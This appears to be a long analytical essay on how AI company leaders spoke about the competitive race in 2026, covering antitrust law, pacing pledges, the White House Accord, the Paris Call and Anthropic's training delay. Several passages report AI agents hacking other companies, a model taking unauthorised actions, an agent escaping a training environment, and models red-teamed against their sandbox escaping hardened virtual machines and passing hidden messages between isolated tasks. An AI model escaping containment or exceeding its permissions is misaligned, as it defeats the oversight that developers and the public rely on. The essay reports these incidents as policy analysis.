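The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law, and neither had encouraged the companies. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space". According to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), he also warned companies about sharing information and collaborating unlawfully.

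Three days after Amodei's essay, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once. He thinks the regulation would keep new competitors out and the exemption would let the existing ones stop competing. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. His concern is fair for any rule that small developers could not afford to follow, though Amodei's proposals apply only to frontier companies.

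A month earlier, Ferguson had called competition among AI developers healthy. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that he cited the near-weekly release of new models as evidence. Hassabis had described the same competition in May as a prisoner's dilemma. Antitrust officials mostly judge competition by whether customers get better products sooner, and by that measure the race is a success.

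Other officials left more room for cooperation. In September a senior American official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposals for joint safety work before deciding whether the proposals were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. As the title indicates, the official's European counterpart thought competition made AI safer. The two American agencies are rewriting their general advice on cooperation between competitors, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July. They withdrew the previous version, from 2000, in December 2024.

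Congress seems no easier to persuade. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. By October the Trump administration was calling the request "moat-digging".

The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of September. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) describes it as an inquiry into harm to consumers, so it is not a sign that the agency suspects the companies of illegally coordinating a slowdown.

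### Whether the law explains the silence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not forbid an executive to say that rivalry among AI companies, including his own, is dangerous, because saying so is not an agreement with anyone.

An AI company's leader takes on more legal risk by adding an offer such as "We will slow down if our rivals do." A rival's acceptance could turn the offer into an agreement, and making it publicly can be enough to cause legal trouble. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, after its chief executive described on a call with investors how a price war with its only rival could end. The FTC relied on a separate law against unfair competition, which applies even if the rival does not accept. A conditional slowdown for safety is very different from a deal on prices, but a cautious lawyer would notice that both offers depend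 on what rivals do.

Fear of antitrust law should have made executives more reluctant to discuss coordinating with rivals than to describe the danger of competing with them, but several did nearly the reverse. Altman raised the idea of an agreement between developers in his 2023 essay, and Amodei and Hassabis publicly discussed coordinating with rivals in January 2026. In 2018, OpenAI publicly promised to stop competing with a safer project and assist it, which Felstead thinks might create an illegal agreement if the company ever kept the promise.

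The timing also fits poorly with the idea that antitrust law discouraged executives from talking about the race. The agencies withdrew their advice on cooperation in December 2024, which left companies less sure of what the law allowed, yet executives spoke more openly about the race in 2026 than they had before.

Antitrust law helps explain why AI companies' leaders say so little about how a joint slowdown would work. A company's lawyers would much rather see a post that endorses "pacing" than one that gives a date and a limit on computing power. The lawsuit is another reason for caution, because the plaintiffs have used even a general statement about competitive pressure as evidence of a conspiracy.

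But an executive worried about antitrust law could always have asked Congress for a law binding every AI company. Altman could have done so with almost no antitrust risk at the Senate hearing in May 2025, where he opposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing AI systems.

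## What the companies did after agreeing to slow down

The customers who sued on 18 September expected AI to improve more slowly. Four days later, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within hours of each other. By early December, both companies had reported delaying important training runs, signed voluntary safety agreements and asked for rules that would bind everyone. Over the same period, their best public models improved faster than the recent trend.

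### Pauses before the September statements

Both companies had stopped some training before their leaders endorsed pacing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for what it does. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

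OpenAI gave two reasons. Its agents had hacked into other companies in July, and its upcoming Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. OpenAI also began monitoring far more of its training. The monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after the post.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

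Each company slowed down without waiting for the other to agree, but only briefly and after accidents. The slowdowns also seem to have overlapped, which would have limited what either company lost to the other. Because both companies were already willing to stop after a scare, another such pause later in the year is weak evidence that the September statements changed anything.

### Cheaper models and a price war

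The models released on 22 September were cheaper versions of existing ones. According to Nolan's *What AI slowdown?* (2026), Anthropic said its Claude Opus 5.5 performed as well as its flagship, Fable 5.1, and cost about 40% less to run than Opus 5, released in July. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, offshoots of Astra, at half the promotional price of the previous generation. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said a price war was making it harder for both companies to profit from their models.

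These releases did not break the promise to pace the frontier, since neither company presented them as a major step up in capability. Anthropic said it had given Opus 5.5 its most rigorous alignment tests so far and the same tier of safeguards as Fable 5.1. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman had backed independent auditors and shared standards but had said pacing did not mean an end to innovation.

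The companies had a commercial reason to show that they were still making progress. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, found that their pledges to slow down had unsettled some of the startups that build on their models. If customers leave when a company mentions slowing down, even an executive who meant the pledge will want to reassure them, and releasing a new model at a lower price is a good way to do so.

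### OpenAI stops training again

In September an AI agent escaped from one of OpenAI's training environments, and the company stopped training and testing its strongest models. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying it did this "at a real competitive cost". Constantin dates the pause only to September, so it may have begun before Altman endorsed pacing on the 12th.

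OpenAI explained its repairs in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. It had built an offline training environment and set its strongest models to attack the barriers around it. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences.

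The pause was therefore useful, but it is harder to say how much OpenAI gave up for it. OpenAI mentioned the sacrifice while arguing that labs need shared rules so that cautious ones are not left behind, which gave it a reason to stress how much it had lost. It still released a new top model in November.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signers as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

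1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models, and neither Mascellino's account of the accord nor Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions such a limit. Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Zuckerberg could sign the accord without contradicting his August warning against policies that would delay American releases "even by a month".

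The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", created no regulatory requirements, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment but no new legal penalty. The signers agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and they left open the possibility that Congress might later turn the measures into law. Amodei told reporters the accord was "a start". Sacks, who two weeks earlier had dared the companies to slow down, was content that they were now "accepting responsibility".

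Outside auditors and board committees could still make a slowdown more likely, because someone has to notice a problem before a company stops for it. Internal warnings are not always enough. Basu notes that the New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to ignore a board committee that received such warnings directly, provided it had the power to stop a training run.

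OpenAI was also launching a personal assistant and other products that day. Altman again gave safety as the reason for delaying the company's stock-market listing. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and people who invest at that price expect growth, as public shareholders do.

### New top models and the Paris Call

On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record on Epoch AI's capability index. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, a model of about the same strength, by 17 November, when Epoch AI compared the two in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Both models were at the frontier, unlike those released in September.

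Anthropic also signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on the day it released Fable 5.2. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, among them France, Canada, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed Trump's accord, so they were willing to make some voluntary promises. Without them, the Paris text could not have served as an agreement among the frontier companies, even if it had included a speed limit.

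### Amodei's five principles for a law

Amodei's essay of 30 November moved from endorsing a slower pace to outlining a law that would require one. Amodei proposed five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies must assess the dangers of their models. Anthropic has long supported this for models on sale.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Companies must test their models and submit to audits.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies must admit them, as Amodei had proposed in September.
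4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies must wait before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Parekh, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law would govern how fast the most advanced models improve.

Only the speed limit and the pacing rule would directly slow anyone down. The rest would let regulators and the public see what companies are doing, and neither limit would be enforceable without that information.

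Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening liability in any way, and wanted companies to remain open to lawsuits even if they could show they had obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz agreed on both points. He called liability vital but not enough by itself, because the incentives are misaligned.

Amodei answered the objection about China by arguing that America has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei backed three bills for that purpose.

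### What Anthropic did without waiting

Amodei also announced measures that did not depend on a law or on what rivals did. He wrote that since September Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, the one unconditional promise in his first essay. This goes further than Trump's accord, which requires an outside auditor to assess a company's controls but not to work inside the company. Karpf's objection still applies, since Anthropic can end the arrangement. If the evaluators published an unwelcome finding and the company acted on it, that would be much better evidence of their independence than their presence in the building.

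The biggest sacrifice was Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay moved the start from November to January. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said the delay was not a response to any security incident and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

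Press reports that day also described a pause in releases. Landymore wrote that Anthropic was holding off releasing its next model, but he quotes Amodei talking about pretraining. The difference matters because Anthropic could use Mythos in its own research while withholding it from customers, but no one can use a model whose pretraining has not begun.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. He was right that six weeks was large relative to such gaps, especially as Anthropic and OpenAI were level. It was also roughly the small step that would have fairly answered Sacks's dare in September. But Anthropic had not published its original schedule, so outsiders could not check whether it would otherwise have been ready in November. It could presumably also use the spare computing power for other work, including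 improving existing models.

Anthropic's other new rule is an experimental 14-day wait. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use it for two weeks in research meant to make future models more capable. Researchers can carry on with the previous model, so two weeks of waiting costs less than two weeks of progress. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one, a wait of *W* days delays the next model by

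*W*(1 − 1/*s*) days.

The table applies this to two illustrative speeds.

| Research speed with the new model, compared with the old | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | About 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

The rule slows research most when a new model would have sped it up most, so it is a sensible way to slow recursive self-improvement, though a 14-day wait has only a small effect. Anthropic accepted a short wait on its own and proposed one at least four times as long for everybody. Its safety policy similarly separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the industry.

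Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. One morning's price is poor evidence of why people bought, but it counts against the idea that shareholders will punish any delay, however short. They may have expected a six-week delay to do the company little harm.

### OpenAI proposes a ceiling

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a proposal. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control over the future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to commit to this. The first of their two principles, as Constantin describes them, is that labs should agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and loosen those limits as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that a lab should have to show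 that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each threshold.

OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Pachocki had proposed this the week before and published OpenAI's scores.

Labs can easily compare such a number if they all use the same text and count words in the same way. But it mainly measures what a model learns in pretraining. OpenAI's August pause was in reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to complete tasks. A lab could use reinforcement learning to make its agents far more dangerous without improving their perplexity. OpenAI would partly address this by making the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

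Constantin points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, in The Information, reports that Altman had earlier taken employees through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to pace AI, let alone get every developer to agree.

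OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* is also ambivalent about rivalry. Altman and Brockman wrote that "competition drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power", yet they wanted shared rules because competition can leave careful labs behind. They included OpenAI among the labs that lose ground by being cautious, but did not say as plainly as Amodei that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom.

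Landymore thought the headline about Altman's worries could have come from a satirical newspaper, since Altman runs one of the companies going too fast. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had stopped training its best models in September. The criticism fits the new proposal better, because OpenAI did not limit itself first while it waited for the other companies.

### What each step cost

A company that gives up time on its best models loses ground to rivals that keep working. The table lists the main steps, including the two pauses from before 12 September.

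| Step | The company's own announcement | Reason | Cost against rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause and postponed training run | 18 August | July breach and Astra's hacking ability | Some, though Anthropic was pausing at about the same time |
| Anthropic's pause of several weeks | About 1 September | Two incidents in July | Some, for the same reason |
| OpenAI's September pause | 23 October and 30 November | An agent's escape | "Real", according to OpenAI |
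| White House Accord | 29 September | Run of security incidents | Almost none, since the main rivals signed the same terms |
| Paris Call | 9 November | Diplomatic initiative | Very little, since the terms are loose |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | 30 November, as already under way | September promise | Little time, some risk of leaks |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 30 November | Precaution | At least six weeks on one model |
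| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 30 November | Precaution | Probably days per model at first |

Each step that required a real sacrifice came from one company acting alone, without a promise from the others, although the leaders had spent months explaining that a company could not do this. The joint agreements required almost no sacrifice. Fear of rivals evidently does not rule out a pause of a few weeks, at least for a leading company.

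Anthropic's pretraining delay is the best evidence that the September statements affected conduct, because no accident forced it. But the company announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, while Congress was preparing for new leadership and calls for restrictions were growing. The timing was close to ideal for a company that wanted credit for restraint, though the delay was the same length whatever the motive.

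There is no comparable public record of a pause at Google DeepMind or SpaceXAI in these months. Hassabis and Musk had endorsed the direction on 12 September, and their companies signed Trump's accord, which committed them to controls and audits but not to a slower pace.

### Whether progress slowed

In his September essay, Amodei said that the companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", but that progress would "still seem fast". By that standard, he could have kept his word despite a rapid advance in the autumn, provided AI improved more slowly than it would have otherwise.

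The gaps between releases do not suggest that the companies slowed down. Anthropic took 60 days to go from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and released Fable 5.2 only 48 days later. OpenAI took at most 75 days to go from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. But release dates are a poor measure of pace, because Opus and Fable are different lines of models, and a company can release often while improving little each time.

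Epoch AI's index is a better measure because it combines many benchmarks into one scale. In September, Epoch AI estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, held the record at 169 until Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November. The record therefore rose 5 points in 67 days, compared with about 2.6 points at the earlier rate.

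The result depends heavily on the end date because the best score rises in jumps. If no model beats 174 by 11 January, the average gain since 3 September will have fallen back to the old trend. A real slowdown would also be hard to see this early. If the companies had halved the pace on 12 September, the best score would have risen by about 1.6 points by 5 December instead of 3.2, a difference much smaller than Fable 5.2's single jump. After a year the difference would be 7 points, which would be easier to distinguish from the timing of one release.

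Even a longer series would start with models that the companies were already building. Developers plan and train a frontier model over many months, so the November releases mostly reflect decisions made before the September statements. Anthropic's postponed pretraining should affect a model that customers would otherwise have seen in 2027.

The index also covers only models that Epoch AI can test. OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model in September, when it announced the result that carried a Millennium Prize. The index could therefore flatten while research speeds up, because companies are holding more models back, or rise while research slows, because they are releasing models sooner after training.

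No company has published what it would have done without the promise to slow down. Training schedules and computing plans, recorded in advance, would supply that baseline. Companies will not show these documents to their competitors, but embedded evaluators could read them. An evaluator who saw in January that Anthropic had started its training run at least six weeks late, and had not moved the computing power to other capability research, could confirm a slowdown that no public benchmark would reveal for months.

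## Why executives avoided the subject: the cases compared

AI industry leaders spent years saying little in public about the danger of competing with one another, but by the end of November 2026 Amodei and Altman were both asking for rules that would slow their own companies. The table compares five of these leaders on the five questions, before and after June 2026. The "before" rows cover a much longer period, so they include each man's clearest statements as well as his usual ones.

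| Leader | Period | Rival | Is the race a danger? | Own company included? | Remedy | Condition for acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Before | Google in private; any AGI developer in 2018 and 2023; China in 2025 | Yes in 2018 and 2023, seldom afterwards | Yes in 2018 and 2023 | Help a safer project; slow down together | A safer project is nearly there; others coordinate |
| Altman | After | Other frontier labs | Partly, though he also praises competition | Yes | Shared limits on capability | Other labs accept the limits |
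| Amodei | Before | Mostly China | Yes, but briefly | Sometimes | Export controls, testing | China loses access to American chips |
| Amodei | After | Other frontier companies; China | Yes | Yes | Embedded evaluators, then limits on speed | None for evaluators and a six-week delay; a law or agreement for more |
| Hassabis | Before | Other companies and countries | Yes, most plainly in May 2026 | Yes | International bodies, a slower pace | The whole world agrees |
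| Hassabis | After | Other companies and countries | Yes | Yes | A standards body that could coordinate a slowdown | Others take part |
| Musk | Before | Google, then OpenAI; all labs in 2023 | Yes in 2023 | No | A six-month pause; a company of his own | All labs pause |
| Musk | After | Anthropic and OpenAI, as competitors | Not stated | No | Amodei's plan, without detail | None stated |
| Zuckerberg | Before | Labs that might arrive first | No, arriving late is | No | Build faster, spread AI widely | None |
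| Zuckerberg | After | Labs that build for companies and governments | Only if they win | No | Superintelligence for everyone | None |

Hassabis changed least, because he had regretted the race all along. Altman partly returned to what he had published in 2023. Amodei changed most. In January he treated competition with Hassabis as something the two of them could work out, but by November he wanted a law to limit how fast either could go. Musk and Zuckerberg have still not included their own companies.

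When these men wanted to slow down, they nearly always wanted everyone to slow down at once. They also tended to see the danger in somebody else first. OpenAI's founders saw it in Google, Anthropic's founders saw it in OpenAI, and both companies talked about China in Washington.

### A justification in three steps

Altman, Amodei and Musk each warned that AI could be catastrophic and then helped to found a company to build it. Their reasons differ in detail but share a structure:

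1. Someone will build the technology anyway.
2. It is better that we build it than that others do.
3. Our taking part does not make the race much worse.

Founders often say that someone would build AI anyway and that they would be more careful. They seldom state the third assumption their argument needs, which is that their arrival won't make other companies hurry too much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing companies would build AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A new company would build it with a 10% chance of catastrophe, and has a one-in-three chance of getting there first. If the others don't change course when it arrives, the overall risk falls from 20% to 16.7%. But if its arrival makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to every company's risk, the overall risk rises to 21.7%. The founders would then have made catastrophe more likely, even though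 both of their stated claims were true. In this example, joining increases the overall risk if the extra hurry adds more than 3.3 points.

Most of what executives said about competition is consistent with this argument. A complaint about a careless rival supports the claim that it is better for the executive's own company to build AI. A warning about China does too, and it also suggests that someone will build AI anyway. Even a warning of extinction supports the argument, because the more dangerous the technology is, the more it matters who builds it. But an executive who says that rivalry among AI companies, including his own, makes a catastrophe more likely casts doubt on the claim that his own part does little harm, and his listeners can reasonably ask why he doesn't leave.

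In the essay *What just happened?*, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI also disputes the first step, arguing that "someone else would do it" was largely circular. Many of the people likely to build chatbots if OpenAI did not were safety-minded researchers at other labs, who justified their own work the same way. The essay recommends choosing as if on behalf of everyone who reasons the same way, which would make it much harder to justify racing "because we're the good guys". But Zuckerberg and the Chinese developers did not enter the field for safety's sake, so some competitors would have remained even if everyone worried about safety had held back.

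### How the argument fits each company

In his 2015 email to Musk, Altman wrote that nobody could stop the development of AI and that someone other than Google should get there first. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, but Altman did not consider how a new competitor would affect Google's pace. According to *What just happened?*, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, paid fairly little attention to OpenAI's early language models until Geoffrey Irving moved there from OpenAI and pressed his new colleagues to catch up. In 2020, Irving helped start DeepMind's first large language model.

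At least one person at OpenAI raised the problem early. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, quotes the New Yorker's account of a presentation to executives by Page Hedley, the company's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley suggested that OpenAI might avert a "catastrophic" arms race by building a coalition of labs. He recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" The quote rests on Hedley's memory of a meeting about nine years ago, but it fits Brockman's email of January 2018, in which refusing to race recklessly was also a way to compete.

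Altman also argued that racing could reduce the danger. *What just happened?* recalls him saying, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress would prevent an "overhang", a build-up of computing power that somebody could later use all at once, with sudden and dangerous results. The author later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, and concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. He may instead have changed his mind, but the plan is hard to reconcile with his earlier argument, since new factories would add to the computing power he had warned about.

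The third step matters most to Anthropic because its founders claimed they would do more than limit their own harm. In his November essay, Amodei describes the original belief that such a company could "reduce the overall risk from AI" across the industry. If Anthropic worsens the race more than its example improves other companies, it has no reason to exist by its own standard. *What just happened?* argues that there is a blind spot here. While still at OpenAI, Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 advanced chips, and so helped create the race that he later founded Anthropic to improve.

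Amodei had worried about such a race long before he had a company to defend. Alexander cites a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he feared an "arms race" in which companies would let safety slide. He hoped to make the organisations cooperate. As Anthropic's chief executive he said much less about this for years, though the number of competitors had grown. He is unlikely to have forgotten the idea or come to think it trivial. The contrast is what one would expect if the founding argument had held him back, but it does not prove this, because an employee can speak more freely than a chief executive on many subjects.

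Amodei also had a chance to reduce the number of competitors. During OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, its board offered him the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both, according to *Two Anthropics*. The essay treats his refusal as proof that he cared about safety, and argues that no other proof would have required a greater sacrifice. But the refusal also left two companies racing where there might have been one, and in Gan's model fewer competitors mean less danger. Amodei still had good reason to refuse, because a merger forced on OpenAI's angry staff might have produced a new rival within weeks.

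DeepMind has less to fear from the subject. Its founders started before the others, wanted no competitors, and can say that OpenAI brought the race to them. When Hassabis calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, he supports his own account of what went wrong. He still has to defend his decision to compete so hard once the race was under way, and his defence is that he could only have watched from outside. This may be why he raised cooperation between companies as early as 2025.

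The problem is worst for Musk. He had already co-founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and by 2023 a second group had founded Anthropic as a counterweight to OpenAI. If he said that xAI was part of a dangerous race, he would have to explain why a third counterweight should work when, by his own account, OpenAI had become part of the problem. He has mostly avoided the question by saying that AI will happen with or without him, which is the first step of the argument but gives no reason to want xAI in particular.

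### Worsening the race and still doing good

A company can help cause the race and still be a net benefit. This is a founder's best reply, and Amodei wrote something close to it in November when he conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field". In the example above, suppose the new company's haste adds five points to everyone's risk, but the company also persuades its rivals to adopt better safeguards. If those safeguards cut each rival's risk by more than 2.5 points, the new company has done more good than harm.

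An executive who replies this way can mention the race without contradicting himself. He replaces the claim that his company does little harm with the claim that the good it does outweighs the harm, which he then has to show.

The evidence would have to include anything rivals did sooner because of the company. One awkward case for Anthropic is the rumour about Claude that reportedly led Altman to bring ChatGPT's release forward by months. A defender of Anthropic would want to show that such cases are rare, or that OpenAI would soon have released ChatGPT anyway.

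An assessment of Anthropic's strategy would also have to include what rivals did more carefully because of the company. *Two Anthropics* proposes comparing how fast capabilities spread between labs with how fast safety practices do. If safety practices spread faster, the strategy is working. According to the essay, the evidence up to May 2026 leaned the other way. Embedded evaluators would make a good test case, since Anthropic committed to them in September and OpenAI soon promised the same. One could measure the time from Anthropic's commitment until OpenAI's evaluators started work with real access, and compare it with the few weeks or months a rival needs to match a new model. A practice that a law or a scandal would have forced on everyone should not count in Anthropic's favour.

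The people who know most about the effects of competition between AI companies usually have a stake in the outcome. A commenter under the essay *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* observes that even honourable people tend to rationalise when the danger is so hard to measure. *What just happened?* compares the problem to an investor who believes the market is in a bubble but plans to sell before it bursts. The plan might work, but it depends on what everyone else is about to do, and the investor inflates the bubble in the meantime. Outsiders with access to release plans and internal debates would be better judges than the founders or their critics.

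### What the other explanations would lead one to expect

Executives may have had simpler reasons to avoid the subject. The explanations differ in who should speak first, when, and to whom.

| Explanation for the silence | Who speaks first | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the race undermines the company's reason to exist | Employees, former employees, and leaders who did not set out to join a race | Once there is a remedy that lets the company stay in | Any audience |
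| Investors and recruits would take fright | Companies that are not raising money | Well away from a sale of shares | Colleagues before investors |
| Washington rewards talk of China | Leaders who want little from the administration | When officials care less about beating China | Journalists and foreign audiences before Congress |
| Companies fear legal trouble | Anyone about the danger, nobody about a joint slowdown | After an exemption or official guidance | Regulators before the public |
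| Leaders think rivalry is minor or useful | Whoever changes his mind | When the evidence changes | Everyone, in private as in public |

The need to please investors explains some of the early pattern. OpenAI made its promise to stop competing while it was a small non-profit, and Hassabis, whose money comes from Alphabet, has spoken more freely than founders who had to raise their own. Investor pressure explains the events of 2026 much less well. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. Amodei still published his essay in September, when the sale was only weeks away, and markets fell the following Monday (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*).

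Anthropic's prospectus also warned potential investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. A long list of risks is weak evidence of candour, though, because companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

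*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in the filing. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's central business plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it. In his essay six weeks earlier, Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". He presented competition to the public as a danger that called for restraint, while his company told investors it was a reason to press on. Investors evidently did not keep him from naming the race, but they seem to have affected how Anthropic described it to them.

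By then investors also had less power over Anthropic than the explanation implies. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Some investors might even welcome a joint slowdown, because the companies could spend less on training while still selling their existing products, as iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, points out. The same article casts some doubt on Altman's stated reason for postponing OpenAI's listing. The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already considering a delay because of its valuation.

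Fear of putting off recruits is a poor explanation for executives' silence in 2026, because more than a thousand employees had described the competitive pressure before most of the chief executives did. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, wrote in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. If he is right about his colleagues, executives who kept quiet about the race were not protecting staff morale.

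The wish to please Washington explains well what executives said in 2025. Altman talked about China at a hearing on winning the AI race, while Hassabis mentioned companies to a journalist who had asked what kept him up at night. It explains 2023 less well, when Altman proposed licences to the Senate but still justified them mainly by what powerful models could do. It also fails to predict that executives would speak up in September 2026, because the White House had not changed its mind. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) recounts that President Trump called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy" two days after the essay appeared. But the administration was no longer the only audience in Washington that mattered. Berkowitz reports that with the midterm elections 51 days away, legislators were begging the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to do something about AI. Executives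 who expected a new Congress to regulate them had a reason to speak that they had lacked a year earlier.

Felstead notes that even a groundless fear of antitrust law can deter companies from working together. That fear may explain why plans for a joint slowdown were vague, but not why executives failed to describe the danger of rivalry, since describing it carries little legal risk.

Sincere belief is the best explanation for Zuckerberg, who has argued for years that more competitors make AI safer and whose conduct fits what he says. It is much less convincing for the others, because their private or early remarks show they took the danger of a race seriously.

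The executives could, however, have sincerely believed that the danger was still some years away. This explanation fits the timing of the change best, because the developments that alarmed Amodei and Altman, above all the July breach, were new in 2026. An executive who thought in 2024 that racing would become dangerous only near the end could have kept quiet then and spoken up in 2026 without changing principles. The warning would still have come very late, since companies need time to reach an agreement.

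Some commentators go further and doubt that the executives ever meant their warnings about AI. Alexander answers that Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology, and that researchers with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. This is strong evidence that the fear of AI is real. But people can be honest about a danger and still avoid looking at their own part in it, so the evidence doesn't explain why executives who felt that fear left out their companies' contribution to the danger.

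*What just happened?* describes something similar. Years ago its author voted down a post about the safety community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, apparently because they feared alienating OpenAI, and was later horrified to find the vote. People who wanted influence over the companies had learned to avoid the subject without being ordered to, and an executive whose life's work rests on a similar argument has far more reason to avoid it.

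### Why the front-runner spoke first

If the founding argument kept executives quiet, it seems Anthropic's chief executive should have been the least likely to raise the subject. His company was ahead, and by his own reasoning the leading company speeds up everyone else. He also had the most need to believe that his company made the industry safer.

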